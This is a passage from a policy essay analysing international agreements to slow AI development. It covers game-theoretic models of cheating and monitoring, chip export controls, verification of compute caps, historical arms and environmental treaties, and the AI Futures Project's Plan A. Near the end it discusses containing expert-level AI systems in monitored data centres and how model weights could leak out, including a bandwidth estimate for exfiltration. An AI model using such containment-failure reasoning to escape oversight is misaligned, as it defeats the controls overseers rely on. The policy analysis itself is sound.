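Sharing safety research would help if both countries run to completion. In that case, the risk after a one-year pause by the leader alone is 94%. It falls to 62% if the follower learns about safety twice as fast as Gan assumes, and to 47% if the follower keeps its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Members of an agreement would therefore have good reason to share their safety methods with outsiders, even while guarding their capability research.

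Two of the policies in the table make the leader safer but make the world more dangerous in the main case. The first is a ceiling on the danger a company may create each month. It reduces the risk for the leader alone from 75% to 65%, but with the follower racing, it raises the global risk from 80% to 97%. The second is a lag like the AI Futures Project's proposed nine-month rule, under which researchers may use only older models. It reduces the risk for the leader alone to 68% but raises the global risk to 87% with the follower racing.

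Both rules slow the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most capable. This gives the follower time to get close, so two countries operate very dangerous systems at once. The follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 percentage points to 47 under the ceiling and to 36 under the lag.

This complicates the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing development late, when better AI can help with safety research. But the project's risk-ceiling proposal would let the government relax the ceiling if China accelerated, while Gan tests a ceiling that doesn't adjust this way. Gan's result is therefore a strong argument against one country adopting fixed late-stage rules alone, but a weaker argument against rules the government can adjust.

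Spreading the delay evenly works better in the model, but only up to a point. Limiting capability research to 5% of the leader's compute reduces the global risk to 41%, but limiting it to 0.85% raises the risk to 67%. Under the lower limit, the leader takes 47 months to finish, the follower catches up just as the leader finishes, and nearly all of the risk comes from the follower.

These percentages are for one scenario and change considerably with its assumptions. If the transition takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the best one-year pause by the leader alone leaves a 49% risk, and a two-year mutual pause leaves 26%. The order of the policies is more informative than the numbers, though Gan warns that the calculations don't establish a universal ranking.

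### When work moves abroad

If companies can escape a cap by training elsewhere, some of the restricted work will continue outside the agreement. Economists call this leakage. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) explains that when some countries restrict emissions, high-emitting industries become more competitive in the others, whose emissions rise. Fear of leakage was one reason the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that limited greenhouse gas emissions from industrialised countries.

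There is little evidence on how much AI work would move to countries outside the agreement. In Gan's simple model, relocation raises the speed of the outsider's own research (*a*). Doubling *a* alone would cut the catch-up time from 12 months to about eight. In the full model, an outsider that added only chips would need four times as many to double its research speed. A few relocated clusters wouldn't give a large country that many. Experienced researchers might have more effect, because they would also bring the leaders' methods.

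Members could discourage relocation with rules like those in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The treaty limits each country's production and consumption of the chemicals, with consumption defined as production plus imports minus exports. A factory gains little by moving abroad if it can't sell back into its old market. Members of an AI agreement could similarly ban sales of any model trained above the cap, wherever it was trained. This would weaken the commercial motive for leaving, but it wouldn't deter a government that wanted AI for its own military or research.

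### Why countries stay out

Restraint by one country reduces a danger that threatens everyone, so a country may prefer to leave the restraint to others. No world government can force it to join or stay, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members must prefer staying to leaving.

Suppose that a country that restrains itself loses 5 units and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 2. No country would restrain itself alone. If three countries do it together, each gains 3 × 2 − 5 = 1. If one leaves, the other two would lose by continuing, so they stop too, and the country that left gets nothing. A fourth country would get 3 by joining but 6 by staying out, so it stays out. The agreement is therefore stable at three members, whether the world has ten countries or 200.

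*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) analyzes a model of this kind and one with repeated interaction. In both, a treaty can do little to improve on having none when many countries share the resource.

Larger benefits from restraint can make the problem worse. If restraint benefits every country by 4 units instead of 2, two countries that restrain themselves gain whatever the others do, so they can't credibly threaten to quit when a third leaves. The stable agreement shrinks to two members. Barrett calls this result "important yet depressing" in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*. When there is much to gain from cooperation, deterring free riding requires stiff penalties, which governments are often reluctant to impose because the penalties also hurt their own economies.

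It helps that few countries matter for frontier AI. Barrett stresses that an agreement between two countries is very different from one between three or more, because the larger group may be unable to sustain full cooperation if its members can renegotiate. A deal between the United States and China would avoid that problem, but only until a third country gets close to the frontier.

A country that stays out of a climate treaty avoids a cost, while a country that stays out of an AI agreement might also gain a military or economic lead. According to Reddy, companies can't slow down because they compete with other companies, and governments can't restrain their companies because they compete with other governments. But if a single reckless developer could cause a catastrophe, one country's restraint achieves little unless the others join, and each may be willing to join if it expects the rest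 to do so. That is closer to a coordination problem, which is easier to solve.

A treaty can attract more members by requiring less of them. After the United States announced that it would not ratify the Kyoto Protocol, Canada and Japan refused to ratify without generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests and land. Granting the credit kept both countries in the treaty but meant that it reduced emissions less. Barrett argues that a treaty has to secure participation, compliance and a substantial change in behaviour together, and that improving one usually makes the others harder to achieve. For example, every country might accept a training cap of 10^29 FLOP, but only because it would have no effect for years.

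The Montreal Protocol did better by making it costly to stay out and cheaper to join. It provided for a ban on trade with non-members in the restricted chemicals and products containing them, and rich countries had spent $2.27 billion by July 2007 paying poorer ones to comply. Members never had to impose the ban. Barrett argues that non-members believed the threat because the ban would have served members' own interests by protecting them from leakage.

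### Denying chips to outsiders

An AI agreement could limit outside countries' access to AI chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An international agency would set safety rules for frontier AI and monitor whether states followed them. Members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state the agency had not found compliant. A state that later changed its policy could buy chips again.

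The supply chain makes denying advanced chips to other countries more practical than most trade sanctions. Many stages of production have only one to three suppliers, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods that governments control has between six and 59. The essential companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so these five governments could deny the best chips to nearly everyone else. The restriction would also be narrow, since Belfield and colleagues estimate that such chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

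Belfield expects the exporters to cooperate because they wouldn't want another country to become a "compute haven", the AI equivalent of a tax haven, and undercut companies that followed the rules. The same self-interest made the Montreal ban believable. But exporters would lose sales, and chip companies would lobby against the policy.

He accepts that denying countries chips would encourage smuggling, research into methods that need less compute, and efforts to build chips at home. It could also create resentment, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has, by dividing states into those that are allowed to have a powerful technology and those that are not. He mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large buyers that might object.

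Belfield also relies on chips being hard to stockpile, because each generation is soon out of date. That holds while the leaders keep advancing, but a cap would slow them, so an outsider's old chips would stay useful for longer. Better algorithms would also let the outsider do more with those chips. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, a capability that takes 80,000 H100s to train today would need only 800 two years later.

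China is the hardest case. Belfield thought his agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. The chip agreement would then resemble existing export controls. Those controls have left Chinese developers only months behind. In 2024 he described an independent Chinese supply chain as "years if not decades away", and Bessent still gives a similar assessment. But Beijing has been restricting imports of American chips to support its own industry, so the threat of losing them may do little to deter it. If Chinese factories eventually produced more good chips than the country needed, China could also sell the surplus to other states the agreement had cut off.

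Denying hardware to outsiders would be far more effective if China, the largest potential outsider, joined the agreement. The American and Chinese governments could then jointly control exports from the American-led supply chain and the Chinese one. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would direct its non-proliferation efforts mainly at states outside the agreement. It would start with export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and would also use diplomacy and economic sanctions.

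Countries outside the agreement would still have the chips they bought earlier, and members would need to track where new ones went. Belfield suggests giving each advanced chip a unique identity and recording every transfer in a registry. He thinks it could start with reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. If China joined, the registry would have to cover its chipmakers too.

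## What keeps the parties from cheating, and for how long?

Even if the United States and China both joined an agreement, each would worry that the other was secretly continuing development. To deter cheating, a government must detect it and respond before the cheater gains a decisive lead. In Gan's model, the time available to do this, called the response window, shrinks throughout a pause because both countries keep installing chips, and a voluntary agreement stops being workable after about 19 months. The mechanism is more convincing than the 19-month figure, which depends on payoffs and a monitoring cost that Gan chose for illustration.

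### Why each side would want to cheat

Gan treats the agreement as a game between two governments, each of which can pause its capability research or secretly continue it. The pause is stricter than a compute cap because it stops all capability research and allows only safety research.

Each country values its survival at 1 and control over the strategic outcome at a further 4. The two share control equally unless one gets ahead unopposed. A catastrophe destroys all of this value. Its probability is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A country's payoffs are therefore:

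- both pause: 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- it advances while the other pauses: 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- both advance: 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- it pauses while the other advances: 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Both countries prefer a joint pause, which is worth 2.5 to each, to a race, which is worth 1.0. Lower risk accounts for 0.9 of the difference and lower spending for 0.6. But each country does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. If the rival pauses, advancing yields 3.2 and pausing yields 2.5. If the rival advances, the values are 1.0 for advancing and 0.6 for pausing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so without monitoring both countries race.

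Monitoring helps because a country that catches its rival cheating in time can restart its own programme, which cuts the rival's payoff from 3.2 to 1.0. The threat to restart is credible only if the country's government would prefer a race to staying paused. In the example it does, because its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from staying paused. Restarting recovers half of the strategic control, which adds 1.2 after allowing for the risk of catastrophe, but it also subtracts 0.6 for extra development and 0.2 for added danger to the country's survival. If a race were much more dangerous than Gan assumes, the government might prefer to stay paused, and a rival that knew this could cheat freely.

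Politics could also weaken the threat. NIPP (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is usually reluctant to call out violations or act on them because it wants to protect the arms control process. The US may keep observing an agreement long after its opponents have stopped.

### How much monitoring is enough?

Gan measures monitoring by *m*, the average number of times a month that it would expose a country that was cheating. If the response window is *w* months, the chance of exposing the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). Complying has to be at least as good as taking that gamble:

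2.5 ≥ e^(−mw) × 3.2 + (1 − e^(−mw)) × 1.0

Solving for *m* gives the least monitoring that deters cheating:

m ≥ ln(2.2 / 1.5) / w = 0.383 / w

If the window is half as long, the countries need twice as much monitoring.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27*m*, whether or not anyone cheats. A country will join only if the agreement leaves it at least as well off as a race would, so monitoring can lower its payoff by at most 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. This limits *m* to 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556, or at most one finding every 18 months on average.

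An agreement can work only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. Here, the window must be at least 6.89 months (0.383 / 0.0556), a minimum Gan calls the critical window.

At the start of the pause, the window is 12 months and *m* needs to be only 0.0319, which gives a 32% chance of discovering a cheat in time. That is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, because a successful cheat gains 0.7 over complying and an exposed one loses 1.5. But a secret programme would still succeed 68% of the time. To cut its chance of success to 10%, the countries would need six times as much monitoring, more than three times what they would be willing to pay for. The agreement therefore deters a government that weighs its chances as Gan assumes, but protects poorly against one that is reckless or overconfident.

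### Why the window shrinks

If a follower secretly advances while the leader is paused, the leader has as long to respond as the follower needs to catch up, minus any time the leader needs to restart. This window is initially 12 months long.

In Gan's model, the capability gap stays the same while both countries observe a pause, but their compute keeps doubling every six months. After 24 months, each country has 16 times as much. Research speed grows with the square root of compute, so a follower that began cheating then would do its own research four times as fast as at the start of the pause and would catch up in 5.74 months.

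| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed to deter cheating | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9, the catch-up time reaches 6.89 months and the payoff in the last column falls to 1.0, the same as from a race. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but neither would find it worthwhile. Someone who compared only the two countries' best models would notice no change.

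The date moves a great deal when the inputs change:

| Case | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which the agreement works |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 13.79 | never works |
| Restarting takes one month | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 6.89 | 10.9 |
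| Both do the same verified safety research | 5.44 | 25.5 |

Gan's pause lasts 36 months. From month 31.8, the time remaining is shorter than the follower's catch-up time, so the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could overtake it. The game no longer applies from that point, but this does not mean that the pause fails then.

NIPP's complaint matters even if Washington would eventually act. The rows on restarting show that if officials spent two months arguing over the evidence, the agreement would stop working eight months sooner.

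Cooperation is more valuable when the follower does as much safety research as the leader. In Gan's simulation, this makes a 36-month pause about a third less dangerous. Applying the same reduction to the game lowers the risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8% and raises the payoff from 2.5 to 2.6. Each country then has less reason to cheat and can accept more monitoring. The agreement still lasts longer if checking the safety programme adds no more than 27% to the cost of monitoring.

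In the model, the window shrinks only because compute grows, so freezing the chip stock would stop it from shrinking. This is another reason to limit chips as well as training. The model doesn't account for better algorithms, though. If a partial agreement left research on algorithms unrestricted, better methods would also speed up a secret programme, even with a freeze on chips.

A short pause is much easier to protect from cheating than a long one. If it lasts less than 12 months, a follower that cheats undetected still can't catch up before the leader's scheduled restart. Governments could then renew the pause, but each renewal would have to be shorter than the last. Gan doesn't model renewals, but based on Gan's catch-up times, the second period could last about 8.6 months and the third about 6.5. Each renewal would also require proof that nobody had cheated in the previous period.

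### When the rivals are close

A follower that relies less on diffusion catches up sooner, so the agreement ends sooner. If diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's initial progress instead of 81%, the agreement works only until month 2.5. A follower with as much compute as the leader and no diffusion catches up in 4.4 months. Deterring it from cheating would take 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The countries would not pay for that much, so the agreement could not begin. It could begin if monitoring cost half as much.

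Gan also calculates how far behind a follower that learns nothing from the leader must be for an agreement to begin. The minimum lag is 11.6 months if the two have equal compute, 7.3 months if the follower has half as much, and 4.9 months if it has a quarter. Open-weight models lag by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index. If Chinese developers could stay that close through their own research, an agreement would not work at Gan's baseline cost even if they had only a quarter of America's compute.

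Between countries with equally capable AI, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead immediately. Whether the agreement works, and for how long, then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, the agreement can never work at the baseline cost. If 12 months of progress is needed, the agreement works until month 12.4, and if the cheat has to complete the whole 18-month transition, it works until month 22.8.

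Close races are also the most dangerous in an older model that includes no agreement. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) consider two states racing to build a powerful military technology. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, and each unit of safety lowers its performance by one unit. The winner deploys the technology, and the chance of disaster is one minus the winner's safety level. If there is no disaster, the loser gets a lower payoff than the winner, and the difference represents the enmity between them.

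The model also includes a parameter for how decisive the race is, meaning how reliably a small advantage in performance brings victory. In the extreme case, the better performer always wins and both states know each other's capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its capability lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With enmity at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of disaster. Halving the lead raises the chance to 75%.

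Emery-Xu and colleagues don't model growing compute or a secret breach, so their results can't confirm Gan's dates. But the results support the view that near-equal rivals in a decisive race are in the most danger. In Gan's game, an agreement is also hardest to sustain between such rivals.

Shared benefits, as well as threats, can hold a laggard back. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact needs no outside enforcer. When the rewards for being first are high, however, whether it prevents a race depends on the size of the gap between the two sides.

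### How far to trust the dates

Gan had no evidence for the values assigned to survival and strategic control, and the result is sensitive to both. If control is worth 2 instead of 4, cheating and cooperating have the same value, 1.6, under Gan's formulas, so nobody has any reason to cheat and the agreement needs no monitoring. If control is worth 8, the critical window rises to 8.9 months and the agreement stops working at about month 11.

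The assumed danger matters just as much. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two countries deciding whether to pause work on superintelligence, puts the catastrophic risk of racing at 15% and treats pausing as completely safe. If Gan's game used those risks, with 15% applying whether one country raced or both did, the critical window would be 12.4 months, and the agreement could not begin because the countries would gain too little from it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* nevertheless argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Much of the difference may come from the winner's advantage, which it varies from nothing to winner-takes-all.

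Much higher risks can make the threat to restart development empty. In Gan's simulation of AI development, a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. When the game uses the simulated risks, a leader that caught its rival cheating at the start would be better off waiting than restarting. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement then works until month 10.4. If Gan calibrates the simulation to a 25% risk instead of 75% for a leader developing alone at full speed, the agreement works only until month 0.1.

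In this game, meeting the test makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If each government expects the other to cheat after signing, its best reply is to race too. Signing would then only add the cost of monitoring, so both would refuse the agreement and race.

This problem of expectations is central to *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a model of competing companies. In the model, companies facing a high enough risk of disaster want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each continuing while it waits for the others to give up. Monitoring would help such companies mainly by reassuring them that their rivals had stopped, whereas the governments in Gan's model would cheat on a rival they knew to be complying.

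Gan also assumes that being overtaken is decisive in itself, although a follower that overtakes the leader during a 36-month pause still finishes the transition second. If only finishing first mattered, the follower wouldn't benefit from cheating. The main concern would then be cheating by the leader, and Gan assumes rather than calculates how long the follower has to respond. If that time starts at 12 months and shrinks as compute grows, the agreement stops working at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

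The game has no false alarms or disputed evidence either. Both would make real monitoring less useful than Gan's, because a government that restarted by mistake would start the race it wanted to avoid. But countries that expect to deal with each other for decades have more to lose from cheating than countries in a single round.

### Transparency can be dangerous

In Gan's game, the only drawback of monitoring is the resources it uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat those resources as negligible compared with those lost to arming or war. They think the main obstacle to arms control is that inspections meant to prove compliance can also reveal weaknesses.

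In their model, inspections must be likely enough to detect cheating without giving the other side so much useful information that it would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep the agreement. If inspections revealed only whether each country was complying, the countries could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. A deal becomes impossible when the least inspection that would reassure one side is more than the other can safely allow.

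Iraq is their clearest example. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. That office had also hidden the weapons programmes, so inspectors needed access to it. The United States was trying to overthrow Saddam, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. The US government took the obstruction as evidence that he still had weapons, which contributed to the 2003 war.

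The naval treaties between the world wars did not need inspections because spies and newspapers could follow the construction of a battleship. Limits on aircraft and armies would have needed them, since civilian factories could quickly switch to military production. Britain refused to accept inspections, partly because inspectors would have seen how small its stocks of war material were.

Better-designed inspections can sometimes resolve the conflict between verification and secrecy. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised it couldn't accept them at its own sites. The 1987 treaty relied on more limited inspections. At one missile factory, inspectors used a sensor to check whether a departing missile was of the banned type without learning the design of permitted missiles.

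Coe and Vaynman's argument applies to data centres, although they don't discuss AI. The same chips may be training a commercial model, serving customers and running military software. An inspector who checked all of this work could learn a company's best methods or a government's secrets. If governments counted that exposure as part of the burden of monitoring, the total could easily be double Gan's figure, and at that level the agreement never works in Gan's analysis. The real burden is unknown, because Gan's figure is also an assumption.

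Transparency also changes how rivals behave if the agreement fails. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities usually reduces risk, because states that see a wide gap compete less. But in a very decisive race it increases risk, because states that discover they are close cut safety to win. They cite two Cold War cases. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and by 1961 the United States had built 40 when the Soviets had four. By contrast, everyone could see from Sputnik how advanced the Soviet space programme was, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite within four months.

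In a more recent book, Vaynman argues that political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings then choose light monitoring, while those that expected deception take a chance on intensive inspections. The United States and China have called each other rivals for so long that light monitoring would probably satisfy neither.

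### What would inspectors have to establish?

Of the three measures, a limit on chips is the easiest to verify, because inspectors need to know how many chips exist and where they are. A cap on single training runs is harder, because inspectors need to know what the chips are doing. A ban on research is the hardest, because they need to know what people are working on.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors would count the chips at declared sites and check that they stayed there. Governments could start immediately, without new technology, and counting chips reveals little about the software. That makes a chip count the closest of the three to the naval treaties.

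Undeclared chips are the weak point. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and they expect that more work could reduce the number of untraced chips to roughly a million. Satellites can usually find a facility with 10,000 or more H100s if nobody is trying to hide it, but smaller ones look like ordinary commercial buildings. If a party deliberately hid chips, inspectors couldn't fully rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

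How much a hidden cluster matters depends on the cap. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 hidden H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three days but need eight years to reach 10^27. With 100,000 H100s, the cluster would reach 10^27 in under ten months. If governments keep lowering the cap, Koopmanschap and Barten expect searching for hidden sites to become unworkable before monitoring known chips does.

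To verify a cap on single training runs, inspectors need to know how many chips a country has and what those chips did. They can leave some jobs unidentified, as long as the unexplained computing is too little for a forbidden run. A country with a million H100s running at 40% of peak performs about 1.3 × 10^28 FLOP a year. To rule out a secret run of 10^27 FLOP, inspectors would have to account for 92% of that total. For a cap of 10^24 FLOP, they would have to account for more than 99.99%, which seems out of reach.

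Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to do the accounting. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. They could also limit the connections between groups of chips, so that each group could serve customers but couldn't easily join a large training run. Or secure processors, like those proposed for adding up a run's compute, could confirm what each chip was doing without revealing the code, as the sensor did for missiles. Most of these methods still needed years of development when Scher and Thiergart wrote, though they thought physical access could often substitute for them. But more access means more exposure, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Two governments that suspect each other of spying would also find it hard to trust a shared data centre.

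A research ban would be the hardest to verify, because much of the work needs little compute. In the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, the measures that bear most directly on research are whistleblower protection, interviews and monitoring of researchers' workplaces. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers and interviews to be effective, and both have been used in arms control. They could expose a secret programme with hundreds of staff, but a few researchers with a good idea might go unnoticed. Interviews with leading scientists would also be among the most intrusive inspections a government could accept, because those scientists often know what their employers and governments most want to protect.

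## How do partial agreements compare with comprehensive ones?

The provisions that would close the most loopholes are the hardest to verify, so governments that want to limit AI will probably begin with something narrower. Supporters of partial agreements hope a narrow deal would grow into a stronger one, while critics expect rivals to shift their efforts to whatever the deal leaves out. Past treaties have had both results.

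### Three treaties that began with part of the problem

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and battlecruisers at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The five powers also agreed to build almost no new ships of this kind for ten years. They couldn't agree on a total for cruisers, the next size down, so they only limited each new cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns.

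The navies then competed in cruisers, many of them built up to the limit. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to stop this, and in 1929 the US Congress authorised 15 more. In London in 1930, eight years after the first treaty, the United States, Britain and Japan capped their heavy cruisers at 18, 15 and 12. France and Italy did not accept these caps. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and the limits ended two years later.

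The shift to cruisers didn't cancel the treaty's effect, because a 10,000-ton cruiser was no match for a 35,000-ton battleship. Better algorithms would be a much closer substitute for a larger training run, since they would eventually let developers train an equally capable model under the cap. But governments have a reason for restraint that the naval powers didn't have, because an AI system that escapes control also endangers the country that built it, while a battleship mainly threatened other countries.

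The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 displaced more of the activity it was meant to limit. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had discussed banning all nuclear tests, but they disagreed about inspections to check whether underground tremors were earthquakes or explosions. The United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union offered three. The three countries settled for banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance. The two superpowers had carried out about 570 tests by the end of 1963, and they later carried out nearly 1,200 more, all underground.

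The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty did a lot for public health because fallout dropped sharply, even though France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. It did much less to slow weapons development. The parties had declared their aim of ending all tests, but a complete ban opened for signature only in 1996 and is still not in force.

Shared release rules are the closest AI equivalent. They would keep a dangerous model away from the public while companies continued to build more capable ones. But fallout was a by-product that governments could remove without giving up the weapons. AI's main danger is the capability itself, and a company contains a model less reliably than rock contains an explosion, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

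The Montreal Protocol of 1987 also started modestly. Twenty-four countries agreed to freeze their use of five ozone-destroying chemicals, known as CFCs, and to halve it by the late 1990s. Within three years the parties had decided to phase the chemicals out by 2000, and in 1992 rich countries brought their deadline forward to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has since joined, and countries have phased out about 99% of the ozone-depleting substances the protocol covers.

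Trade restrictions and payments to poorer countries, which Barrett emphasises, explain why so many countries joined the Montreal Protocol. The treaty became stricter for other reasons. The parties can tighten the cuts for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, which binds all of them without new ratification. Expert panels review the science at least every four years. Industry also came to support the treaty quickly. DuPont, the largest producer, had substitutes to sell and announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

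The first limits also applied directly to the chemicals that did the damage, so the parties could strengthen the treaty by changing a number. To strengthen their treaties, the naval and nuclear powers had to negotiate about something they had left out, usually because they couldn't agree on it the first time. This suggests that governments could strengthen a cap on all of a developer's R&D compute more easily than a cap on single training runs. They could lower the R&D cap over time, but they would have to reopen the training-run agreement to cover experiments.

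The Montreal Protocol is nevertheless the most favorable of the three comparisons. A country that gave up CFCs lost no military advantage, and scientists could measure the ozone layer from the ground and from satellites. AI has no agreed measure of danger and no equally useful, harmless substitute for general capability. Even for CFCs, many of the substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, and the parties didn't agree to reduce those until 2016.

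### A comprehensive deal that lets development continue

A comprehensive agreement could slow AI development without stopping it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is a year-by-year scenario that its six authors present as a recommendation, not a prediction. They assume that without a deal, developers would build superintelligence in 2030. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 that delays it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, the first author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the change over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

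The deal begins with chips. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the scenario, explains the steps in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and trace existing ones through customer records and the size of data centres. The AI Futures Project estimates that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. They then move the chips into licensed facilities that the other side's auditors can inspect. The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop.

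Once this is in place, companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek continue to train and sell models, but only up to a capability ceiling, which both governments raise at the same time and rate. Developers have to publish their AI research, including how they train their models, though customers' conversations stay private. Other countries later join in exchange for data centres, access to the models and a share of the wealth.

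In the mid-2030s the governments stop raising the ceiling, at about the level of the best human experts. For the rest of the decade, very large numbers of these AI systems work on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Developers keep them in sealed data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them. In the story, development towards superintelligence resumes in 2040, but the pause can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved, according to an interview with the co-author Daniel Kokotajlo on the *80,000 Hours Podcast* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

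Plan A becomes comprehensive, as defined here, once the other states able to build frontier AI join. It is far stricter than a cap on individual training runs but allows much more development than the agreement Scher and colleagues propose.

### Why not stop completely?

The scenario compares Plan A with four alternatives. One of them, Plan S, is a full halt that its supporters hope would last 25 years or more. Alexander gives four reasons for moving faster than Plan S would allow.

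He is most worried that the deal would fall apart. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, stopped working properly in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran was fully in effect for barely two years. A Plan A co-author cited a 50% chance that a slowdown would fail within ten years. At that rate, if the risk is the same every year, an agreement has a 47% chance of lasting the 11 years from 2029 to 2040 and an 18% chance of lasting 25. Assuming constant risk may understate a long halt's chances, since agreements that survive their early years often become more stable.

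The second reason is the 1.5% of chips that auditors might miss. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million chips worldwide. If China owned a tenth of them and hid 1.5% of its share, it would have about 30,000 hidden chips. If each were as fast as an H100, they would need almost 12 years at 40% of peak speed to repeat one of today's largest training runs, though better algorithms would shorten that. A secret project would have no competition during a full halt, but under Plan A it would also have to keep up with legal projects that were advancing. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo thinks it couldn't.

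Alexander's third reason is that chips and algorithms keep improving, so dangerous training would eventually need only equipment nobody can track. His fourth is that advanced AI might help prevent other disasters, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics. He thinks all four allow a delay of decades at most.

Scher and colleagues at MIRI, who want a halt, concede that their agreement would mean giving up the American lead in AI, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking leaks of sensitive information through inspections. They still prefer it because they consider a race to superintelligence much more dangerous.

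That is an argument against racing, and it is consistent with Plan A. Barnett makes a better argument against Plan A in *The Closing Window*. He calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it can cause a catastrophe itself, substantially help develop a model that can, or be modified to do either. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. Nobody knows how to prove to another government that every copy has been deleted, since training already spreads copies over many machines. He concludes that preventing the training is much easier than containing the resulting model.

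The expert-level systems that developers would deliberately build under Plan A would almost certainly meet his definition, because their job is to do AI research. Plan A relies on the data centres to contain them. Alexander says network connections would be so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Barnett says the best open-weight models are about a terabyte. For copying a model of that size to take more than 20 years, the data centre would have to leak less than 1,600 bytes a second. A data centre with customers sends out far more than that, so the equipment would have to check nearly everything that leaves.

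The choice between the two depends largely on whether a decade of containment or several decades of abstention is more likely to fail first. There is no good evidence on either. The people who wrote the plan aren't firmly committed to one side. In the online discussion of the scenario, one of them wrote for the AI Futures Project that Plan S was a serious proposal and "might even be better than Plan A".

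### Objections to Plan A

Governments may never adopt Plan A. Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the chance of Plan A or something similar at 5–20%. Semafor's *View: A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan to a fairy tale in which world leaders put politics and greed aside. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post argues that if politicians came to believe superintelligence was close, the US government would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands and negotiate with China. The scenario doesn't include this possibility, although the government has nationalised companies before.

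The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that Plan A is only half of a deal. The plan describes in detail how each government could monitor the other's chips, and how each could destroy the other's computing power if it gave up its own. But it gives almost no procedure for making decisions together, which is a serious omission because the governments would have to agree every time they raised the ceiling.

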